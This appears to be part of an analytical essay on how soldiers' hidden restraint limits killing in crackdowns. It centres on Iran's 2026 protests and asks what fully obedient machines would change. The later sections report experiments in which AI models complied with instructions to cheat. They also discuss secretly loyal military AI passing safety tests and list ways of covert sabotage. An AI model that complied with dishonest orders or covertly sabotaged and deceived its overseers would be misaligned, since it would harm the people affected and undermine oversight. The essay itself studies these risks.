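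Observers found few open defections in Iran. *Is Iran at a Tipping Point?*, from the London defence institute RUSI, reports few credible signs of them at high levels. Good Authority mentions isolated accounts of soldiers who would not fire. Hooman Majd writes in *A Lethal Choice* that seemingly not one officer refused to give the order to shoot, unlike in 1979. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February and killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Even after that, *Why the Islamic Republic Still Stands* (Asadzade 2026) found no credible reports of significant defections from the Revolutionary Guards or the military leadership. Asadzade attributes this to a dense network of institutions that do not depend on one man.

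These assessments are much better evidence about open defection than about hidden restraint, which foreign analysts could not have seen during a blackout. RUSI suggests that when a government uses elite units on a large scale, ordinary ones may be refusing orders or failing to shoot to kill. It found limited evidence of such use in January. The Media Line, by contrast, says that elite Guards units have the main responsibility in acute situations, and Strachota takes the use of regular Guards forces against crowds as a sign of how threatened the government felt. If RUSI is right, ordinary forces did most of the killing, so it is unlikely that a large share of them were holding back.

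### How many people died

Estimates of the death toll differ so much that almost any effect of restraint would be hidden. The government's figure is 3,117, including members of the security forces. The government described 2,427 of the dead as "martyrs", according to L'Orient Today, and the other 690 as "rioters", according to the UN mission.

Iran Human Rights, based in Norway, counts deaths that it has verified directly or through two independent sources. HRANA, a US-based activist news agency, relies on a network inside Iran and was accurate in earlier rounds of unrest, according to Gulf News' *Death toll from Iran's crackdown on protests rises beyond 7,000, activists say*. Its later totals appear in the *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026*, JinNews' *47 day report* (2026) and Ava Today's *HRANA publishes the names of more than seven thousand people killed*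 (2026). The two highest figures come from media reports. One is from TIME, which cited two senior Health Ministry officials, as summarised by The Jerusalem Post. The other is from Iran International, a Persian-language channel outside Iran, which cited classified documents.

| Date in 2026 | Who gave the figure | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January | Iran Human Rights | At least 3,428 protesters |
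| 21 January | Iranian government | 3,117 |
| 25 January | TIME | Up to 30,000 on 8 and 9 January |
| 25 January | Iran International | More than 36,500 on 8 and 9 January |
| 28 January | HRANA | 6,221 confirmed, 17,091 under investigation |
| 13 February | HRANA | 7,005 confirmed, 11,730 under investigation |
| 24 February | HRANA | 7,007 named |

The official figure is almost certainly too low. HRANA's list gives a name, date of death and city for each person, while a list from the Iranian president's office has only 2,986 people. Iran Human Rights' *Iran Protests Death Toll* (2026) says that the group's partial count was already higher than the government's. An unnamed Iranian official quoted in The Jerusalem Post also gave a higher figure of at least 5,000 dead, including about 500 security personnel.

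It is harder to say how far the true toll exceeds 7,000. Between 28 January and 13 February, the number of deaths HRANA was still investigating fell by 5,361, but its confirmed total rose by only 784. If no new cases arrived in that period, HRANA confirmed about one in seven of the cases it closed. At that rate, the remaining 11,730 cases would bring the total to about 8,700. If all of them proved genuine, the total would be about 18,700. HRANA may have closed many cases because they were duplicates or because frightened families would not talk, so the lower projection could easily be thousands too low.

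The claims of 30,000 or more need stronger evidence than their publishers have provided. TIME's figure matched a hospital count of 30,304 by Amir Parasta, a German-Iranian eye doctor, who said it covered only the period up to 9 January. One specialist told TIME the true toll was almost certainly higher, because many victims never reach a hospital. Another warned that intimidation and disrupted records can distort such counts.

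Iran International says that the death toll reported by the Guards' intelligence organisation rose from 12,000 to more than 36,500 within two weeks, and that even the security agencies did not know the final number. Iran International's own estimates for the worst-hit cities outside Tehran add up to about 10,400. For the higher toll to be correct, Tehran and the rest of the country would have to account for another 26,000 deaths.

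Later investigations have not settled the matter. In March the UN mission said that security forces had killed and injured people on a "staggering scale", but that it could not yet give a precise estimate. In August, Chaharmahaliyan was still citing the government's 3,100 and HRANA's 7,000. The mission's September report found killings on a massive scale in every province and at least 221 dead children, close to the 219 HRANA had counted in February. This makes HRANA's list slightly more credible, unless the mission relied on it.

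The highest figure is nearly twelve times the official one. Without compensation, q would have to be 0.91 for hidden restraint to change a toll that much. The highest plausible q for the shooters at Kent State, 0.4, changes a toll by a factor of less than two. Even the government's count and HRANA's list of names differ by more than that, a factor of about 2.2. As with Nicaragua's official toll, miscounting would outweigh any effect of restraint in a comparison between crackdowns.

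### Soldiers with guns behind them

Nobody can yet measure what the threats against Iran's forces achieved. The Soviet army of the Second World War left far better records, though they cover battle rather than crackdowns. Stalin's Order No. 227 of July 1942 required each army to place armed blocking detachments behind unreliable divisions to shoot soldiers who panicked or fled.

The political scientists Jason Lyall and Yuri Zhukov studied such methods in *Fratricidal Coercion in Modern War*, using monthly data on Soviet rifle divisions compiled from millions of personnel files. They found that coercion kept some soldiers from fleeing but increased casualties and reduced initiative. In *Fighting for Tyranny*, Arturas Rozenas, Roya Talibova and Zhukov similarly found that soldiers from places where Stalin's government had repressed more people before the war were less likely to shirk and more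 likely to fight to the death, but won fewer medals for bravery.

Coercion reduced the kinds of shirking in these records, such as desertion and surrender, which a superior eventually notices. The loss of initiative may partly reflect the shirking that remained, as men did only what their officers could see. Medals are an imperfect measure of initiative, since officers may also have been slower to recommend men from places the state distrusted.

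In a crackdown, less initiative could save lives. Security forces in Fardis chased people down an alley, which a soldier who shoots only when an officer is looking would not do. But a frightened soldier may shoot more than anyone asked, to prove his loyalty. The Soviet evidence can't show which reaction is more common in a crackdown, because an army at war wants its soldiers to show initiative in killing, and a ruler facing a crowd may not want that.

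Syria's 2011 crackdown is more relevant to the question. For *"By All Means Necessary!"*, Human Rights Watch interviewed more than 60 defectors from the Syrian army and intelligence agencies. They said that commanders had told them to stop the protests by all means necessary, and about half said they had received direct orders to fire at protesters or bystanders. Defectors also said that security agents watched the troops and that soldiers who disobeyed risked being shot. Several said they had seen officers or agents kill men who refused.

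These witnesses had reason to stress the threats, since some had taken part in operations that killed civilians. They had also left despite being supervised, so their accounts can't show how well supervision worked on those who stayed. But accounts from so many different units make it hard to doubt that the army used such threats, which gave a soldier more to fear from the armed agent behind him than from unarmed protesters.

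The Syrian accounts also show a limit to this method. An agent can control a soldier on the street, but not when the soldier is on leave or alone at a checkpoint at night. The men Human Rights Watch interviewed eventually escaped. Coercion probably made them fire some of the shots they would otherwise have withheld, but then drove them to leave the army.

### What countermeasures cost

Regimes have a limited supply of loyal men. In 2013 the commander of Iran's police said that the Special Units had at least 60,000 deployable personnel. Iran International reports clashes at more than 4,000 locations, so an even spread would put about fifteen men at each. The clashes did not all happen at once, but a government facing protests in 400 towns still has to use less loyal men whom it would rather keep in barracks.

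Loyal men posted behind the line to make others shoot are not shooting themselves. If a watcher is as deadly as the average rifleman, posting him there increases the total fire only if he recovers more than he would have added from within the line. For example, if he stands behind ten men who withhold a tenth of their fire and makes them all obey, he recovers one man's fire, the same amount he would have added himself. If they withhold less than a tenth, the ruler gets more fire by putting him in the line. A ruler therefore does better to tolerate a low level of hidden restraint, though one who fears a mutiny may post watchers anyway.

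Secrecy and fear can also reduce obedience. Saberi's officer described "100% confusion" in the Special Units and wrote that all the officers at his station believed the regime was collapsing. An officer who expects the regime to fall has more reason to avoid killing anyone, because he may soon have to answer for it. The leadership hid its plans from officers it distrusted, and so lost the chance to reassure them.

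The political damage to the regime may take longer to appear. Habibpour and Grewal (2026) argue in *Iran's Massacres Will Haunt the Regime* that the killings gave a large share of Iranians a personal grievance. Some of those people are the parents and cousins of policemen, so more of the men sent to carry out the next crackdown may be reluctant from the start. Habibpour and Grewal also note Pahlavi's promise that police and Guards who took no part in the repression could keep their jobs. That promise rewards an enforcer for secretly holding back, provided he can later prove it.

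Despite all this, the crackdown worked in the short term, and hardly anyone was still protesting by mid-January. But the uprising may have come close to succeeding. The Wall Street Journal's *The 48 Hours When Iran’s Future Hung in the Balance* (2026) concludes that it did, and that stopping it took a crackdown far deadlier than the one in Tiananmen Square.

### How much restraint survives

Aim is the hardest thing for officers to police. At 50 metres, raising a rifle barrel by two degrees lifts the bullet's path by about 1.75 metres, so a shot aimed at the chest passes over everybody's head. An officer standing behind a line of men can easily see whether a man is firing, but would struggle to see a two-degree change in aim, particularly at night, when much of the killing in Iran took place. Close supervision should therefore stop men from withholding fire before it stops them from aiming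 high.

The wounds in Iran suggest that many shooters aimed at people. Human Rights Watch (2026) found evidence that many protesters had gunshot wounds to the head and torso. Chaharmahaliyan quotes a doctor who had reports from colleagues in Iran and said that injuries were most often to the head, neck and chest. His account covers the injured as well as the dead, so it is less skewed toward fatal wounds than autopsies are. But people shot in the leg could more easily stay away from hospital, and no count of wounds includes the shots that missed. He also said that in parts of southern Tehran, security forces attacked people with knives and machetes when their ammunition ran out, which is hard to reconcile with widespread reluctance in those units.

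A rough upper estimate for Iran might start from the 0.4 at Kent State, where officers hardly controlled the firing. If selection and supervision halved that, and other units made up for half of what remained, restraint would have lowered the toll by 10%. Neither halving is based on a measurement, and the true reduction could be close to zero. Using HRANA's count, excluding the 214 dead affiliated with the regime, a 10% reduction would mean about 750 lives saved. Using the official toll, it would mean about 350, and using Iran International's, about 4,100. In February, HRANA still had 11,730 possible deaths to investigate.

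## How large a margin would fully obedient machines remove?

Machines that carried out every order would remove whatever restraint soldiers and police still show after a regime has selected, watched and threatened them. In Iran that restraint may have prevented a tenth of the killing, or none of it. A ruler with such machines would also have no reason to fear that his forces might refuse orders or change sides. That fear may prevent far more deaths than soldiers do by secretly firing high, although the evidence for its effect is weaker.

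### Three changes compared

Suppose, as an illustration, that a crackdown killed 100 people, the soldiers secretly withheld 30% of the killing, and nobody made up for it. The formula gives a full-compliance toll of about 143, so obedient machines would have added about 43 deaths. If countermeasures had already cut the withheld share to 10%, the soldiers would have killed about 129 people, and machines would have added only about 14.

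Any estimate of the effect of losing the threat of defection has to rely on Perkoski and Chenoweth's data on uprisings. On one reading of their odds, a nonviolent uprising that won military defections had a 3.5% chance of a mass killing, compared with 23% for nonviolent uprisings in general. If using machines that cannot defect raised a country's risk from 3.5% to 23%, and a mass killing meant 1,000 deaths, the expected deaths from mass killing would rise from 35 to 230.

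| Change | Deaths before | Deaths after | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines replace soldiers who withhold 30% of the killing | 100 | 143 | 43 |
| Machines replace soldiers whom countermeasures have left withholding 10% | 129 | 143 | 14 |
| Rulers no longer have to fear defection | 35 (expected) | 230 (expected) | 195 |

The figure of 195 assumes that the association is causal, although a regime's weakness could explain both the defections and the lack of a massacre. The effect can still matter if it is only partly causal. If defection accounts for more than about 22% of the gap between 3.5% and 23%, losing it causes more deaths than losing a withheld share of 0.3. If the withheld share is already down to 0.1, the threshold is 7%.

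If Perkoski and Chenoweth's comparison was with violent uprisings, nonviolent campaigns with defections had about a 20% chance of a mass killing. Raising that chance to 23% would add 30 expected deaths, fewer than the 43 from losing hidden restraint.

On the other hand, every uprising in the data faced human soldiers, so even rulers whose troops never defected could worry that they might refuse orders. The risk under a ruler with no such worry could therefore be higher than 23%, and no historical dataset can show how much higher. Many mass killings also exceed 1,000 deaths.

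The 43 deaths occur in a crackdown that would happen anyway, while the 195 is an average over many uprisings. Losing the threat would cause about 20 more out of every 100 uprisings to end in a massacre and would not affect the other 80.

The two losses would also make each other worse. If soldiers withhold 30% of the killing in a massacre that leaves 1,000 dead, machines would kill about 1,430. Those 430 extra deaths add 15 expected deaths if the chance of a massacre is 3.5%, and 99 if it is 23%.

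### When each loss would matter most

Hidden restraint would have to be very common to save as many people as the threat of defection does in the table. Machines would add 195 deaths to a toll of 100 only if q were 0.66, and the highest plausible value for the men who fired at Kent State is 0.4.

The threat of defection deters a ruler only if he takes it seriously. The hypothetical ruler who needed to be more than 50% sure of obedience would hold back if he put the chance at 40%. With machines certain to obey, he would give the order, and every death they caused would be additional. If he was already 80% sure of his soldiers, he would have given the order anyway, and machines would add only the deaths that those soldiers would have prevented by firing high or refusing. Automation is therefore most dangerous where the ruler doubts his army, as Algeria's may have done in 2019. It would probably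 have changed less in Iran, where the security forces had already shown they would kill thousands.

A ruler would not need to automate his whole force. In Belgrade, the police commanders' evasion worked because Milosevic had only about 300 especially willing men to send instead. Machines that could do the work of a few thousand policemen might have made up for most of that evasion. They would have made little difference to Deng in 1989, since he had more willing divisions than he needed.

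Even a ruler with fully obedient machines could have good reasons not to use them. Bolivia's president fell in 2003 although his army obeyed him. If a ruler expects a massacre to bring more people into the streets or turn his own ministers against him, he may be safer negotiating.

Automation could also reduce the number of uprisings. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that the threat of automated violence alone could keep tyrants in power, much as fear of the police often does today. In the illustration, the number of uprisings would have to fall by about 85% to offset the rise from 35 expected deaths to 230. If it fell further, fewer people would die, but the population would have lost one of its main ways of removing a tyrant.

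### The human check, and what machines might do better

The main argument against automated enforcers is that they would remove a human check on violence. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, and so seize power without human supporters. Human Rights Watch argues that machines lack people's natural inhibition against killing one another.

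Part of the evidence for that inhibition is poor. Human Rights Watch quotes a retired US Army Ranger on the "intense resistance" most men feel to killing, but the quotation comes from Dave Grossman's book *On Killing*, which relies heavily on S. L. A. Marshall's discredited figures for how few soldiers fired in combat. The policemen in Belgrade who let the convoys through are better evidence that human enforcers can act as a check, though they may have acted as much from fear of backing the losing side as from reluctance to kill.

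The opposing argument is that machines could kill fewer people because they do not panic or take revenge. Human Rights Watch concedes that autonomous weapons would not respond to threats in fear or anger. This could matter a great deal, because enforcers sometimes kill people they were not ordered to kill. The formula for F left these deaths out, but a comparison with machines has to count them.

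Suppose again that 100 people died and that soldiers withheld 30% of the killing they were ordered to do. If 40 of the deaths were unordered, the other 60 are the 70% of ordered killing that the soldiers carried out. With full obedience, 60/0.7, or about 86 people, would have died, 14 fewer than actually did. If only 20 deaths were unordered, 80/0.7, or about 114 people, would have died with full obedience. Assuming nobody compensates, obedient machines lower the toll whenever the unordered share of deaths is larger than q.

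Nearly all the killings on Bloody Sunday went beyond orders, and so did those at Kent State if nobody gave an order to fire, so obedient machines would have killed almost nobody in either place. In Iran, the security forces reportedly had orders to show no restraint, so few killings can have gone beyond orders. Obedient machines would therefore tend to protect crowds from undisciplined troops when the government wants few deaths, but they would tend to put crowds in more danger when it wants many.

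These calculations assume that the machines correctly identify who is dangerous. Human Rights Watch doubts that they could, because peaceful protesters may push and shove, cover their faces or carry mock weapons, and a machine could mistake a person defending himself for an attacker. It also argues that machines could not calm a crowd by talking to it. Human Rights Watch co-founded the campaign Stop Killer Robots, and its doubts are partly predictions about technology, which rapid progress in AI may prove wrong. These limitations matter only to a government that is trying to spare peaceful people, not to one that wants to fire into a crowd.

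Machines might also be more accurate than people, which could add more deaths than their obedience would. If they fired as many rounds as a fully obedient human force but hit people twice as often, the toll of 143 could rise to about 286. The increase would depend on how quickly the crowd fled and when the commander stopped the firing. Greater accuracy could save bystanders if the orders were to shoot only a gunman. A machine also doesn't need to shoot in self-defence, so a cautious government could let it wait longer before firing than a frightened policeman would.

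Supporters of automation can also argue that a machine can record every order. Historians still don't know what Chinese commanders told their troops on the night of 3 June 1989, or whether anyone ordered the guardsmen to fire at Kent State. A ruler who expected a court to read his exact instructions might hesitate to give them.

But the ruler would usually control the records and could delete them. Even the Ohio guardsmen's sign-out sheet for rifles disappeared. Records would therefore deter a ruler only if someone outside his control kept a copy. Human Rights Watch also points out that it is hard to hold an operator criminally liable for what an unpredictable machine did, or its developers liable under civil law.

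### Would the machines obey?

The best experimental comparison of human and machine obedience to unethical instructions involves cheating for small sums of money. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for someone else to report the results of ten die rolls. Higher reports earned more money, up to six cents a roll. Another 975 people received these instructions and earned more if they followed them. The researchers also gave the instructions to the AI models GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a second experiment, the task was to report income subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross.

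People followed only about 25–40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, while the models followed about 95% in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task. Warnings reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's instructions. After a general reminder about fairness and integrity, three of the four models still cheated most of the time in the die-roll task.

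Cheating in these experiments is very different from using lethal force. A participant who refused to cheat lost a few cents, while a soldier who refuses to shoot may go to prison or be killed, so people in a crackdown would probably obey more often than the participants did. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. Models may also refuse violent requests more readily than requests to lie about dice. Their lower compliance in the tax task suggests that the subject matters, and Köbis and colleagues think the models may have recognised tax evasion as a familiar kind of wrongdoing. The experiments do show that a machine's compliance depends on its training and instructions, so nobody should assume that it is always 100%.

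People may also behave less honestly when they give orders to a machine. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported their own die rolls, but only about 15% chose complete accuracy when they instead set a machine's goal on a dial running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". Köbis and colleagues suggest that a vague goal lets people benefit from cheating without explicitly asking for it. A ruler might similarly tell a machine to clear a square by midnight and never mention shooting. In Beijing, vague orders left each soldier to decide where to aim, and some fired into the air. A machine with the same goal might choose whatever clears the square fastest.

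Developers can also train AI systems to reject such orders. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. They observe that people who seize power illegitimately have historically needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and that AI could make this cooperation unnecessary. They therefore want Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that such power grabs have required, and to refuse to help as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

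Askell and colleagues allow Claude to refuse openly, as a conscientious objector, but they tell it not to sabotage tasks, deceive the people legitimately in charge of it or secretly withhold effort. They give this rule because people cannot yet verify whether an AI system's values are good. A model willing to disobey secretly for good reasons might also do so for bad ones, and its developers would struggle to notice and correct it.

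Unlike a soldier who deliberately fires high, a machine that followed these rules would refuse openly. Its operator would learn of the refusal at once, as China's leaders learned of Xu Qinxian's, and could switch to another system. The refusal would save lives only if the operator had no substitute ready in time. Rules against deceiving legitimate overseers might not stop a model from deceiving a ruler who had stolen it. Askell and colleagues write that Claude no longer owes its overseers the same support if somebody steals it or bypasses Anthropic's official processes.

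Machines running the same model would also tend to make the same decision. In a human force, some soldiers may fire high while others shoot to kill, but identical drones might all refuse or all obey. On average, a 30% chance that the whole fleet refuses saves as many lives as soldiers whose reluctance reliably prevents 30% of the killings. But a ruler can test a fleet in advance and reject a model that refuses, which he can't do with soldiers who hide their reluctance. Davidson and colleagues warn of the reverse danger, a military system that passes its safety tests but is secretly loyal to one person.

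It is unclear how many crackdowns even a well-trained model would refuse to join. Claude's constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that some specialised models don't fully fit it and that training is imperfect. A ruler could also lie to the model by describing the protesters as armed insurgents, and the constitution notes that Claude often can't check what people tell it.

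Much of the guidance concerns whether a use of power is legitimate, which could be hard to judge in some cases. It lists the suppression of dissidents as illegitimate, but an elected government whose police shoot at an unruly march may not seem to be grabbing power. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) criticises the document for never mentioning "human rights", although an earlier version referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A rule based on human rights could be simpler to apply here, because UN principles from 1990 forbid the police ever to use firearms to disperse a nonviolent assembly.

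*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review commentary, observes that society usually reserves conscientious objection for people with genuine moral commitments, such as soldiers and doctors. Whether Claude has such commitments is a hard question, but if it reliably refused to help with a crackdown, protesters would be equally safe either way.

Most of this does not apply to simpler weapons. A drone that only detects human shapes and attacks them cannot judge whether an order is lawful. A ruler who wants guaranteed obedience would do better to buy such drones than to use a general-purpose AI model, which might refuse.

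### Armed machines and crowds by late 2026

Governments can already buy weapons, such as the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, that could attack a crowd with little human involvement. There is no well-known case of a government using an autonomous weapon to kill protesters. It could have happened without being recognized, since witnesses could not easily tell whether a person was steering a drone.

Police use remotely operated machines against crowds. On 28 November 2026, during protests against Prime Minister Edi Rama, Albanian police flew drones over the main square in Tirana and dropped tear gas on demonstrators. *À Tirana, des drones largueurs de gaz lacrymogène pour réprimer la contestation* (Sula, 2026) reports that the Albanian police had never done this before. According to Militarnyi's *Albanian Police Use Drones to Disperse Anti-Government Protests* (2026), each time the drones had dropped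 six canisters, they flew back to ministry roofs for six more.

The drones were part of a larger operation that also used water cannon and ground-launched tear gas against a crowd in which some people threw stones and Molotov cocktails. Hospitals treated 61 people after the clashes, and protesters marched on the government building again the next day. Tirana shows that police in a European capital can put weapons over a crowd without placing officers in front of it. The repression there was neither lethal nor autonomous, but replacing the gas canisters with grenades would not be a large technical step.

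In 2016, police in Dallas ended a standoff by using a robot to set off explosives that killed a sniper. It was the first time police had killed a suspect this way, according to *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* (Har and Lauer, 2022). The target was a single armed man, and officers made the decision.

Greenwood (2026), in *What Can We Do About Drone Attacks on Civilians?*, describes a steep rise since early 2024 in the use of cheap, short-range drones to kill civilians deliberately, and has begun to collect cases in a public database. One of the images shows a Russian first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers by watching video from its camera, attacking World Food Programme vehicles in October 2025. Such attacks show that physical distance and a video screen do not stop people from killing civilians, though they can't show how many pilots refused or missed on purpose.

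Few laws would prevent police from going further. *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says that no laws protect Americans from police use of armed drones and robots. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, says that police must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons at an assembly. In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, but The Science Diplomat reports that they did not decide whether the rules would be binding. The talks take place under a convention on conventional weapons, and Human Rights Watch notes that states there have focused on armed conflict, so a resulting treaty might not apply to police at a protest.

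### People who could still hold back

Tirana's drones needed pilots and people to reload them on the ministry roofs, any of whom could have worked badly on purpose. Even a fully autonomous fleet would need people to prepare, maintain and update it, and many of the excuses they could give would be as hard to disprove as a soldier's claim that his rifle jammed.

| Person | Hidden non-compliance | What would look the same |
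|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Releases the weapon too late | Wind or a delayed signal |
| Loader | Fits a canister so that it sticks | A faulty release |
| Technician | Reports a fault that does not exist | A real fault |
| Analyst | Marks an empty street as the target area | An error on the map |
| Programmer | Leaves a serious bug in an update | An ordinary mistake |

A drone pilot would find it harder than a rifleman to hide a deliberate miss. His superiors can record the drone's video and every movement of the controls, while an officer behind a line of riflemen can barely see where they are aiming. The soldier in the earlier example would shoot at the crowd rather than risk an expected sentence of more than a year. If a deliberate miss is punished like a refusal, with ten years in prison, and reviewers catch half of all deliberate misses, the expected sentence is five years, so he would shoot.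 Remote control could therefore remove much of the hidden restraint in a firing line before any weapon becomes autonomous.

Technicians and programmers have better opportunities to disobey, and one of them can affect many weapons at once. A technician who disables the control system could ground every drone in the city.

The effect of secret sabotage depends on how the ruler organises the work. Suppose a fleet has ten specialists, each with an independent 10% chance of secretly sabotaging their own part of the work. If the fleet needs all ten to do their jobs before it can fly, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will stop it. If any one of them can get it into the air alone, it stays grounded only if all ten sabotage their work, and the chance of that is one in ten billion. A careful ruler would therefore train spare staff for every essential task.

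He would also find it easier to choose a few hundred loyal specialists than tens of thousands of loyal riflemen, and he could pay the specialists well and watch them closely. But if they disobeyed, he could not replace them as quickly as riflemen. In Leipzig and Belgrade the decisive period lasted only hours, so a technician who grounded the drones for an afternoon could have made as much difference as a police commander who kept his men away.
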